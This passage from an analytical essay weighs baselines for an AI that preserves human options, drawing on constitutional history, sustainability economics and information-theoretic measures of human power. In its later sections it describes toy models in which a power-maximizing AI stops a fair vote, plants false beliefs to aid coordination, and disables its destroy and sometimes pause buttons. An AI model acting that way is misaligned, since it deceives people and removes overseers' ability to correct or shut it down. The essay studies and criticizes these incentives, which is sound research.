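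Together, these ideas suggest four marks of legitimate change, which can be applied to the running example.

| Mark | The vote on options 1 and 2 | The AI's reorganization of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| People start the change | Yes, if residents or their representatives proposed it | No, unless someone with authority asked for it |
| Those affected can contest it | Yes, by campaigning, voting against it or going to court | Hardly, because it consists of thousands of private decisions |
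| People are informed | Yes, if the AI's briefing is accurate and complete | Each business knows about its own part, but not the total effect |
| People can revise it | They can repeal the law, but the valley stays flooded | Perhaps in the early years, but not once the trades are gone |

Even a fair and well-informed vote fails the last mark if its effects are permanent. If the AI required all four marks, options 1 and 2 would count as losses again, and it would have the same reason to stop the vote as under the present-state baseline. It would be better to apply this mark to the voters' authority than to every result. A vote to flood the valley would then meet the mark because people could still decide the next question, but a vote to abolish elections would fail it. Permanent decisions could then face stricter versions of the other three marks, such as a longer debate or an independent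 check of the AI's briefing.

It is reasonable to require that people accept the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses legitimacy partly in this sense, and argues that a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if the people under it don't regard its rule as rightful. Acceptance is a simpler test than the marks, but it shouldn't replace them, because a persuasive AI could produce it. In the study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions than to the average conversation.

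### When the procedures themselves need to change

An AI that protects today's procedures protects part of the status quo. If it had to defend plurality voting because that was the procedure in use when the AI was switched on, it would entrench the rules for making decisions instead of the results.

Thomas Jefferson saw a similar danger in constitutions. His letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. Using a French table of deaths by age, he calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the people who could have consented to it would be dead.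 With the lifespans of rich countries today, the same calculation would give roughly thirty years.

He also answered the objection that a new generation can repeal any law it dislikes. Repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way, and in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct it. With an expiry date, those obstacles work against the people who want to keep the old law. An AI that defends procedures would make an old rule even harder to repeal.

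James Madison disagreed in his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He warned that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would create new factions. If people failed to agree in time, there might be no government at all. Most property rights would lapse with the laws they depended on, so property would lose value as each deadline approached. An instruction for an AI to protect elections would carry a similar risk if it expired while the legislature was deadlocked.

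Jefferson's later proposal avoids much of this. In an 1816 letter, he wrote that it was better to put up with moderate imperfections, and asked for a "solemn opportunity" to revise the constitution every nineteen or twenty years. Similarly, New York has asked its voters every twenty years since 1957 whether to hold a constitutional convention, and they have said no each time. The old rules stayed in force throughout, which suggests that regular reviews need not cause the upheaval Madison feared, though it may also suggest that reviews change little.

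Some constitutions instead make certain clauses unamendable. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, a response to the Nazis' use of legal forms to destroy the Weimar Republic. But such clauses can also protect an injustice. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment meant to prevent any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery within the states, but too few states ratified it.

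People enforce a constitution's unamendable clauses, so enough people can also set them aside. Germany's Basic Law even provides for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt. If a powerful AI enforced such a clause, people might have no way to set it aside, so the AI's designers would need to be far more careful than constitution drafters about what they made permanent.

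The best reply to the objection is to let the protected procedures change. If a country adopted proportional representation by a process that met the four marks, the AI would then protect the new system. Some limit would still be necessary, because each electorate could vote to exclude a few more people from the next one. The AI might refuse to help with any change that took away people's ability to reverse it. This would still be entrenchment, but of one rule instead of a whole constitution.

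A baseline that protects a process for changing society probably has to start with at least one rule that nobody adopted through that process. Madison pointed out that majority rule cannot get its authority from a majority vote, since the vote would bind the minority only if majority rule already applied. Strictly, everyone would have to agree to the rule first, and everyone born later would have to agree too. He thought societies could function only by taking silence as consent.

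### When a fair process closes options

A vote to flood a valley can be fair to everyone who takes part and still close an option for people not yet born, who have no say in it. In Nozick's example, third parties still have everything they had before the fans paid Chamberlain, whereas flooding the valley deprives later generations of land they could have farmed. Jefferson thought even a unanimous nation had no right to impose this kind of burden. In his view, one generation relates to the next as one independent country does to another.

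Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that whoever enjoys them can fairly owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit later generations as well as the one that borrows. In his view, justice requires only that the living not inherit more burdens than benefits. A dam that supplies electricity for a century might meet that test. But to apply it, the AI would have to decide whether the electricity was worth more than the flooded valley, which is the kind of judgment option preservation was supposed to avoid.

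Closing options is also a large part of governing. A treaty that divides the solar system's resources rules out every other division while it lasts. If people could never close an option, they could not sign the treaty or build the dam. The process baseline can reasonably let them close options but make it harder to do so permanently. Sweden usually requires its parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for permanent decisions would give voters time to change their minds. It would also give a say to some people who were too young to vote the first time, though it would not help people born fifty years later.

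Drift is harder to deal with. If managers freely hand one food-supply task after another to an AI, every step may be fair, and by Nozick's principle the result is then fair too, even if nobody is left who can run the system. One answer is that the loss still counts because nobody chose it through a legitimate process. The managers had authority over their own tasks, but no authority to decide that society should lose the ability to feed itself without an AI. However, a record of separate fair decisions would not reveal the overall loss, so someone would still need a fixed earlier date to compare with.

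### Procedures that survive only in form

People can lose control of their society while keeping all its procedures. After Augustus took power in Rome, the Senate continued to meet, and Romans went on appointing consuls until 541, more than five centuries later. An AI that checked only whether the republic's offices still existed would have missed this loss of control.

Advanced AI could drain a democracy's institutions of power without anyone like Augustus taking control, which is part of what people fear from gradual disempowerment. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is the process by which a society chooses among possible arrangements and chooses again later. In their view, legitimacy erodes when others bypass people's channels of participation or make them ineffective. They also note that AI systems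 can make changes within days that might take an organization months, while legislation can take years. If AI finishes reorganizing the economy before a legislature can debate it, even a free and informed debate may come too late to affect the outcome.

People can also lose the practice they need to use a procedure well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns that an institution could keep producing safe results while losing the habits that keep it answerable. A court of appeal would be of little use if its judges had spent twenty years approving an AI's rulings and could no longer find mistakes in them.

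The AI could instead check whether decisions still make a difference. For a single vote, one measure is

effect of the vote = P(the valley floods if the proposal passes) − P(the valley floods if it fails)

An effect of 1 means the vote decides the outcome, and 0 means it changes nothing. Suppose the valley is certain to be flooded if the proposal passes, but if it fails, there is still an 80% chance that a power company will buy the farms and flood the valley. The effect is then only 0.2, however fair the vote is.

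Nobody can rerun a vote with a different result to see whether it would have changed what happened. Across many votes, though, officials could count how often governments carried out winning proposals and how often losing ones happened anyway. The average could mislead, because an AI might let voters decide a hundred minor questions while it settled the few that mattered. Even without AI, governments break promises and markets overturn plans, so votes have never always decided what happens. Someone would have to choose a baseline for how much influence votes should have and decide how far below it to let that influence fall.

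A more direct remedy for the problem of speed is to make the AI wait. For changes above a certain size, it could submit its plan to the legislature and do nothing irreversible until members have had time to debate it and, if they choose, reject it. The delay would postpone the benefits of the reorganization. A country that imposed the delay alone might also lose business to one that did not, so the rule would work best if several countries adopted it together.

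## What sustainability economics says about replacing lost options

If an AI closes two options and opens three others, someone has to decide whether the new ones make up for the old. Environmental economists have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. Each generation uses natural resources such as oil and fish, and leaves behind machines, roads and knowledge. Supporters of weak sustainability think a generation has done its duty if the total value of what it passes on is at least as great as what it inherited. Supporters of strong sustainability think it must also pass on certain parts of nature, because nothing people make can replace them.

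### Passing on an equal total

In his lecture *An almost practical step toward sustainability*, the economist Robert Solow (1992) makes the case for an equal total. He argues that it is neither possible nor desirable to leave the world exactly as we found it. Most natural resources matter for what they do, so people have to conserve a general capacity to produce well-being rather than each particular resource. A generation may use up its copper if it leaves enough of something else for its successors to live at least as well.

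In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, John Hartwick (1977) proposes turning exhaustible resources into machines and living off what the machines and labor produce. Under Hartwick's rule, a society invests all its resource rents, which are roughly what it earns from a resource after paying to extract it.

Suppose an island has ore worth $1 billion after extraction costs. The islanders mine a tenth of it each year, invest the proceeds in ports and factories that earn 5% a year, and spend only those earnings.

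| End of year | Ore left ($ million) | Other capital ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Yearly earnings from the capital ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

After ten years the ore is gone, but the islanders have $50 million a year for as long as they maintain the capital. If they had spent the $100 million each year, they would have nothing left. Solow says the "cardinal sin" is "consuming the rents from mining," rather than mining itself.

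The table assumes that the ore price and the return on capital never change. Hartwick (1976) used a model in which both change, and showed that consumption per person stays constant in an efficient economy that always invests exactly its resource rents.

The result depends on how easily machines can take the place of the resource. Hartwick's 1977 article uses a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

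output = Kᵃ × Rᵇ × L^(1−a−b)

K is the stock of machines, R is the amount of the resource used each year, L is labor, and a and b measure how much machines and the resource contribute. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the economy can halve its use of the resource and keep the same output with 26% more machines, or cut its use to 1% of its original level with 4.6 times as many. Enough machines can make up for almost any cut in R, but output is zero if R is zero. In a 1974 article, Solow showed that such an economy can sustain constant consumption forever from a finite stock of the resource if a is larger than b, the population is stable, and machines don't wear out.

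Solow acknowledges this assumption. He says an economy that could not substitute other things for its resources would be like a watch that can be wound only once. A society can also follow Hartwick's rule for a while and still be living beyond its means. If it extracts its oil too fast, it may push the price down, which makes the rents look small and the rule easy to satisfy.

### When a substitute won't do the job

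Herman Daly, an economist who worked at the World Bank, thought production usually needs both machines and nature, and that one can rarely replace the other. When the sea was full of fish, more boats meant a bigger catch. Once stocks have shrunk, the catch depends on how many fish are left, so another boat adds nothing.

Daly's rules let people harvest a renewable resource only as fast as it grows back, and deplete a nonrenewable one only as fast as they develop a renewable substitute. The second rule allows replacement, but only by something that does the same job. An AI under a similar rule could close one way of growing a region's food after opening another, but not in exchange for better entertainment.

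Most supporters of strong sustainability want to protect critical natural capital rather than every natural thing. Critical natural capital means the parts of nature that perform essential functions nothing else can, such as the ozone layer. Solow also makes exceptions for places like Yosemite that people want to keep for their own sake, but he thinks such cases are rare.

A related rule is the safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. Society keeps enough of a resource, such as a breeding population of a species, to prevent an irreversible loss. In 1978, Richard Bishop added an exception for cases where the social cost is unacceptably large. The burden of proof falls on people who want to destroy the resource, who have to show that saving it would cost too much.

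The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows how such protection can work in practice. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam because its reservoir would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. The Endangered Species Act made no exception for cost, so Congress created a committee that could grant one. The committee refused to exempt the dam, which it considered a poor investment. Congress then passed a separate law exempting the dam, and the valley flooded in 1979.

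Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and in 2025 a Yale-led team reported that the fish was not a distinct species. The valley had also contained family farms and the sites of historic Cherokee towns, which the Endangered Species Act did not cover. The law protected only what someone had thought to list, though Congress could at least override the list.

### Ten options, but not the same ten

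In the running example, the AI passes the weak test because ten options were open when it was switched on and ten are open fifty years later. It fails a strict strong test, which requires every original option to survive, because options 1, 2, 4 and 5 are gone. The world without the AI fails both tests because only eight options are open there and options 1, 2 and 3 are missing.

The weak test is the comparison of totals that Krakovna and colleagues rejected because it hides what an agent has destroyed. Solow's argument is probably the best defense of it, because if options matter only for what people can do with them, comparing totals hides nothing important when the exchange is fair.

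The weak test also gives an AI more freedom than the present-state baseline does. It doesn't have to stop the vote that closes options 1 and 2, because it can open two others instead. But it could also close option 6 (deciding such questions by vote) in return for a new kind of holiday. The people who gain may also differ from those who lose, as when one town's trades disappear and another town gets the new industry.

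The verdict also depends on giving every option the same weight. Suppose options 4 and 5, the two older ways of life, each count as three ordinary options. The total is then 14 at switch-on and 10 after fifty years, so the AI fails. If options 12 to 14 count double, the final total is 13, still below 14. If they count triple, it is 16 and the AI passes. An AI that could set these weights could justify almost any exchange.

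### A list of critical options

A compromise is to protect a short list of critical options and let people and the AI replace the rest. The result then depends on which options are on the list.

| Options on the critical list | Does the AI pass? | What it would have to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Nothing |
| 6 | Yes | Nothing |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Give up the reorganization, and options 12 to 14 with it |
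| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | No | Also persuade voters to reject the proposal, since banning the vote would close option 6 |
| 1 to 10 | No | The same, while still preventing the drought |

If all ten options are on the list, the rule becomes the strict strong test and gives the AI the same incentive to interfere as the present-state baseline does. Listing only option 6 protects the voters' authority and leaves them free to use it.

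Adding a rule that the total must not fall can make the AI interfere again. With options 4, 5 and 6 on the list, the AI leaves the economy alone and prevents the drought. But the vote leaves only nine options open, 3 to 11, so under the added rule the AI has to find one more or stop people from closing two.

As the list of protected options grows, the share of reforms it blocks rises quickly. Suppose a society has 100 options, and each reform closes a few of them at random. A reform is blocked if it would close even one option on the list.

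| Critical options out of 100 | Reforms blocked if each closes 2 options | Reforms blocked if each closes 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 68% |
| 50 | 75% | 97% |

Protecting a fifth of the options could block far more than a fifth of the reforms, and the largest reforms would be the most likely to be blocked. However, real reforms don't close options at random, and people can redesign a reform so that it doesn't close any option on the protected list. Everyone has a reason to add whatever they care about, so the list would probably grow unless people had to justify each addition.

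### Options as an inheritance

Writers outside AI have also proposed keeping options open for later generations. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss made this a principle of fairness between generations in a 1989 book. In *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources* (1993), she describes people now alive as trustees of the planet who also have a right to benefit from it. They must conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that later generations can solve their own problems and satisfy their own values. Two further principles require each generation to pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it and to give people fair access to it.

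She separates diversity from quality by comparing the planet to a trust fund, whose investments might all be good but too similar, or varied but poor. Simply counting options misses this distinction. If options 12 to 14 were three versions of the same career, the total would still be ten, but people would have less variety than before.

Brown Weiss allows new technologies to count as substitutes, so her principle is closer to weak sustainability than the word "conserve" suggests. Her baseline is what earlier generations enjoyed. If each generation compared itself only with the one before, the baseline would move once a generation, with the same risk of gradual loss as other moving baselines.

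Her other examples show that people can lose options without losing the resource. A 1985 report on the Great Lakes warned about toxic pollution that would take a very long time to clear. The water would remain, but later generations might be less able to fish in it, swim in it or supply their cities from it. Brown Weiss also admits that generations can have conflicting claims, for example when poor communities need drinking water from an aquifer that does not refill. The idea has had limited legal force. Anstee-Wedderburn notes in *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* that international law has not recognized it as a binding principle.

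The philosopher Bryan Norton argues against relying on totals. He imagines a generation that turns every wilderness into mines, farms and shopping centers, and invests the profits so well that its descendants are much richer. Norton thinks this generation has still harmed its descendants by permanently narrowing the choices and experiences open to them. In his account, a sustainable generation meets its own needs without closing off options that matter, and each community works out through public discussion which options matter.

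Under Norton's approach, communities would decide what goes on the critical list, instead of an AI's designers. Lists could differ by place, so a farming region might include the valley while a city did not. The weakness is that only people alive now would take part in the discussion, and a community that wants the dam has a reason to leave the valley off its list.

Designers would also have to decide whether distant losses count for less. Page, in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, contrasts the usual practice of discounting future costs with a view based on justice between generations. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $1 million in 200 years counts as about $58 today. An AI that discounted lost options at that rate would give almost no weight to a loss two centuries away. Solow calls discounting a concession to human weakness, or a convenient technical assumption, and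 sees no reason to favor any generation over another.

### What the wealth accounts show

Economists have tried to measure whether countries pass the weak test. One measure is adjusted net saving. As Our World in Data's *Adjusted net saving (current US dollars)* (2026) explains, the World Bank's version is

net national saving + education spending − depletion of energy, minerals and forests − carbon dioxide damage

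A negative figure means that a country is running down its total wealth. IndexMundi's *World* puts the figure for the whole world at 11.48% of national income in 2019, reproducing an older World Bank series that also subtracts damage from air pollution. The lowest value since 1990 was 6.50%, in 1993. The world therefore passed every year in that period, though wealth per person can still fall while total wealth grows if the population grows faster.

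The World Bank also estimates wealth directly. Its latest accounts, in *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), cover 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. The weak and strong tests give different results for the world, and the difference is larger for the Middle East and North Africa.

| Change per person, 1995–2020 | World | Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | +21% | +97% |
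| Produced capital, such as factories and roads | +47% | +138% |
| Human capital, the value of the workforce | +9% | +82% |
| Renewable natural capital, such as farmland and fish | Down more than 20% | Down about 40% |

The Middle East and North Africa had the fastest growth in total wealth per person of any region and one of the two largest falls in renewable natural capital. Globally, the value of marine fish stocks per person fell by more than 45%.

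Total wealth rose despite the loss of renewable natural capital because that capital has a small weight in the total. In 2020, human capital made up 60% of the world's wealth, produced capital 32%, and renewable natural capital only 6%. Using those shares as rough weights, growth in produced capital added about 15 percentage points to the growth of total wealth, while a 20% fall in renewable natural capital took away only about 1.2. The World Bank could not put a separate value on water, and its accounts leave out the atmosphere and the high seas, so any of these could deteriorate badly without directly lowering the total.

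The World Bank's web page for the accounts, *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024), acknowledges that the method implicitly treats all assets as highly substitutable, and that this is unlikely to hold as nature becomes scarcer. The report's early estimates suggest that allowing for limited substitution would substantially raise nature's share of wealth. But it also finds that rising productivity and substitution have so far kept the loss of nature from slowing growth. This is evidence for Solow's side, although the report leaves open how long they can continue to do so.

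UN figures show a similar split. The UN Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023) assesses 163 countries from 1990 to 2019. At an earlier launch event, described in IISD's *Comprehensive Wealth Data* (2022), a speaker said that natural capital had fallen by 28%, or 50% per person, while manufactured and human capital had grown.

Per-person figures make sense for fish, because a larger population has to share them, but they make less sense for options. Doubling the population doesn't halve the option of holding an election, and flooding the valley ends the option of farming it whatever the population.

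### Options have no prices

To compare a lost forest with a new factory, economists need a price for each. Solow uses shadow prices, which are estimates of what things would cost if markets reflected their full value, including their value to later generations. He admits that these estimates involve guesswork. Many environmental assets lack even the market price that minerals have as a starting point, and for those assets he agrees with the economist Karl-Göran Mäler that people will have to keep relying on physical measurements.

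Options are even harder to price, because nobody sells the option of living under a different constitution and there is no physical quantity to measure instead. Researchers can measure human power in bits, but that gives another total rather than a price for each option. The right shadow price for an option would also depend on how good the futures it makes possible are, and preserving options was meant to postpone that judgment.

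Solow replies that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because leaving something out gives it a value of zero, which is usually a worse guess than a careful estimate. Counting every option equally is also a guess. His argument is a good one for publishing rough weights and letting people dispute them, but a weaker one for letting an AI act on them. A government can revise a bad estimate the next year, but an option the AI has closed may not reopen.

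It is also unknown which options will turn out to be critical. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's prosperity depended on cheap coal and that nothing could replace it. A list of critical resources from that year would have included coal but not the ozone layer, which scientists had not yet discovered.

Defenders of preservation answer that ignorance is a reason to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument precise in 1974. Suppose a dam is worth 10, and in ten years people will learn whether the valley is worth 20 (a 40% chance) or nothing. Building now gives 10, and never building gives an average of 8, so building now looks better. But if people wait, they can build the dam only if the valley proves worthless. If the delay reduces the dam's value to 9, waiting gives

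0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4

This argument for delay works only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. It gives no reason to keep an option open forever, and waiting would be a mistake if the losses from delay were large enough.

Future people may also want different things. *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance* lists this uncertainty among the standard criticisms of duties to later generations. The uncertainty is a problem for the weak test, which assumes people today can tell what their descendants will accept as a replacement. Descendants who have never seen a wild valley may not miss one, and an AI that shaped their tastes could make any replacement seem adequate.

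Brown Weiss's principle avoids some of this because it requires variety instead of a guess about what people will enjoy. A list of critical options still reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Its defenders can reply that later generations can remove an option from a list that is too long, but may be unable to recover one that was left off and then lost. That argument works only if the AI lets them shorten the list, and until they do, people must go without any reforms the list blocks.

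## Maximizing human power or holding it at a set level

An AI could also try to give people as much power over their future as possible, without comparing one world with another. Researchers have proposed two ways of measuring that power in bits, the unit of information. Both measure it in a single situation, so neither needs a record from the day the AI was switched on or a forecast of the world without it.

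### Influence as information

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, which they called empowerment. It is measured in the way engineers measure the capacity of a telephone line. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment measures that preparedness without specifying a task.

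The agent's actions play the part of the messages sent, and what the agent later perceives is the message received:

empowerment in state s = the largest possible value of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If eight buttons each open a different door, empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If all eight open the same door, it is 0. If there are two buttons and each opens the other's door 10% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

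Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent that seeks power over its own surroundings. Later researchers had AI assistants maximize a person's empowerment instead. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes empowerment as notorious for requiring a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate it.

Empowerment also counts influence over things nobody cares about. Voters who could choose among a thousand colors for the ballot paper, but had no say in the result, would have about 10 bits of empowerment. Voters who could actually decide between two candidates would have 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment can make this kind of mistake, preferring an interface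 with broad but irrelevant influence to one that lets a person attain every goal they might have.

### Counting the goals people could attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham built a measure around goals. They set it out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI doesn't try to learn what a person actually wants. It takes a wide range of goals the person might have, and estimates how likely they would be to attain each one if they pursued it. In the 2026 version, attainment of goal g from state s is

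C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s, and otherwise γₕ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state, and C is 0 if events come to an end without the goal. The factor γₕ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. The expected value depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so something that only a perfect planner could achieve adds little.

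A person's individual power is

I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is above 1, which favors reliable goals over uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. An option with a 1% chance of success adds only 0.0001 to the sum, so the measure doesn't need a cutoff for how likely an option must be to count as open.

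If a person is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose, and delay doesn't matter, their power is log₂ k bits. If we treat humanity as one person and each option in the running example as one goal, humanity's power is 3.32 bits when the AI is switched on, 3.00 after fifty years without the AI, and 3.32 after fifty years with it. If each of the ten options had only a 90% chance of success, humanity's power would be 3.02 bits, about the same as with eight certain options.

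With more than one person, aggregate power is

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI protects the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, and P falls below 0 however much the other person gains.

Protecting one person against gains for many others takes a larger ξ. The guarantee covers up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, so for eight billion people ξ would have to be about 33. At that value, a person with a tenth of a bit more power than someone else would count for about a tenth as much, so the AI would look after the least powerful person and almost nobody else.

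Finally, the AI combines present and future power:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum over future steps t of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γₕ, between 0 and 1 | Goals that take a long time to attain count for more |
| ζ, above 1 | A few reliable goals count for more than many uncertain ones |
| ξ, above 0 | The least powerful people get more protection |
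| γᵣ, between 0 and 1 | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| η, above 0 | The AI prefers steady power to power that rises and falls |
| ρ, above 0 | The AI is more averse to uncertainty about future power |

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, such as the requirement that adding an unattainable goal must not change anyone's power. The axioms leave the parameter values open, so someone still has to make the ethical choice of what they should be.

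### The case for maximizing

An AI that maximizes human power doesn't measure changes against a recorded state of the world. Replacing plurality voting with a better system therefore carries no penalty in itself, and the date on which operators switch the AI on has no special role. Unlike an AI with a present-state baseline, a power-maximizing AI would probably have favored abolition in 1700, because enslaved people could attain very few goals and its aggregate measure of power gives the most weight to people in that position. New options also count as soon as they open, so the AI would have a reason to keep improving people's situation.

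Such an AI could also be useful without knowing what anyone wants. In a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham placed a person behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The last step matters most, because the person would have been no better off if the robot had stayed in the doorway. However, this was a very easy case, with only one person in a tiny grid.

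### Interference without a baseline

A total can still give the AI a reason to stop the vote in the running example. Suppose, as before, that stopping it affects only options 1 and 2.

| What the AI does over fifty years | Options open | Human power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| Prevents the drought | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Prevents the drought and reorganizes the economy | 10 | 3.32 bits |
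| Does both and also stops the vote | 12 | 3.58 bits |

Even if stopping the vote also closed option 6 (deciding such questions by vote), 11 options would remain and power would be 3.46 bits. Krakovna and colleagues made this objection to empowerment. They thought maximizing it would discourage irreversible side effects but encourage interference, and they saw no way to define an empowerment-based measure that avoided the problem.

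A defender can reply that people might also want a flooded valley with a dam, so an AI that always stopped the vote would make that goal unattainable. The count should include that goal, but the AI would still save two goals by giving up one.

Maximizing also has no natural stopping point. For one person, the AI compares actions by the difference in bits, so it favors going from 1,000 attainable goals to 2,000 as strongly as going from 10 to 20. An AI that had just reorganized the economy would have a reason to reorganize it again as soon as it found an arrangement that opened more options, even if people wanted to be left alone for a generation.

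Some people want fewer options. A couple may marry partly to rule out other lives, and a town may ban casinos because its residents don't trust themselves near one. Heitzig and Potham deal with a related case, in which a person makes more mistakes as the menu grows. If the chance of choosing correctly depends on a rationality parameter βₕ, the best number of options is

k ≈ (e^βₕ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With βₕ at 3 and ζ at 2, this is about 19. The AI stops adding options there because more would make people too bad at getting what they were looking for, not because they had asked it to stop. It gives a wish that everyone in the town shares the same weight as one that nobody has.

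A powerful AI would also find any errors in the measure. If designers list ten versions of the same holiday as separate goals, the AI can raise the score by providing holidays. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. They also expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate, for instance by convincing each side in a dispute that the other was ready to compromise. Everyone might then attain more of their goals, but few would call that empowerment.

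Other measures don't offer an easy check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal attainment and a third measure, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The third measure is the same for working controls as for controls rewired so that every choice produces the wrong result. Even in simulations designed to exclude such failures, the best situation was the same across measures only about half the time. The researchers do not claim that any of the three would be a safe objective on its own.

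### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham respond to errors in the measure by having the AI maximize only softly. It chooses at random, with better-scoring actions more likely:

probability of action a is proportional to 2^(βᵣ × Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-term human power the AI expects after action a, and βᵣ sets how strongly the AI favors actions with higher Q(a). If βᵣ is 0, every action is equally likely. As βᵣ grows, the AI comes close to always choosing the highest-scoring action. A low βᵣ gives up some human power when the measure of power is right, but it makes the AI less likely to choose an action that scores well only because the measure is wrong.

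Suppose the AI in the running example has three plans and uses the final number of bits as Q.

| Plan | Bits | βᵣ = 1 | βᵣ = 5 | βᵣ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.00 | 27% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Prevent the drought and reorganize the economy | 3.32 | 33% | 26% | 3% |
| Do both and also stop the vote | 3.58 | 40% | 65% | 97% |

At 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in their locked-door experiment, the AI would still stop the vote about two times in three. Soft maximization weakens a bad incentive but doesn't remove it. Randomness also adds a risk, because every available action keeps some chance of happening. If the AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something disastrous at each decision, it would probably do so within 1,000 decisions.

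### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their AI would do in several toy models. In one, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI can commit to acting only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row. Asking again catches mistakes but takes time, and γₕ is 0.99 per step. Their formula gives these values for attainment:

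| Answers required (k) | Attainment of the person's goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

The AI does best by asking for confirmation once and then obeying. It obeys because a person whose orders never took effect could not attain either goal. In a similar model in the 2025 paper, the AI asks twice. An AI that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

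This would be a good way to handle a vote on flooding a valley, and it resembles Sweden's rule that parliament must pass constitutional amendments twice. In the model, though, the AI cares only about the person's power at that moment. Heitzig and Potham report that a more patient AI asks for confirmation more often, partly because an irreversible action ends the person's power to change their mind. A very patient AI could ask for confirmation of a permanent decision so many times that it obstructs the decision.

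### Pause and destroy buttons

In another toy model, the AI controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. A person has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without it, and each working button adds 1 bit. Pausing is reversible, whereas destruction ends the AI's help for good. For most parameter values, the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

The AI also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the button often or if its help is very valuable. With y at 100, x at 90 and γᵣ at 0.99, for example, it generally leaves the button on only while it expects a pause in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps.

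These results come from a few equations that model one person, and nobody has shown that a real system would behave this way. They are still worrying, because the gap between y and x grows as people come to depend on the AI. An AI that had run the food supply for thirty years would have the strongest reason to resist being turned off. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is undesirable, since the AI resists only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. But people want an off switch largely in case the measure is wrong, and this AI uses the same measure to decide whether to allow one.

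The researchers suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will stop working or turn against people. Dependence on the AI would then lower the score even before any failure, which would give the AI a reason to preserve human skills.

### Setting a floor

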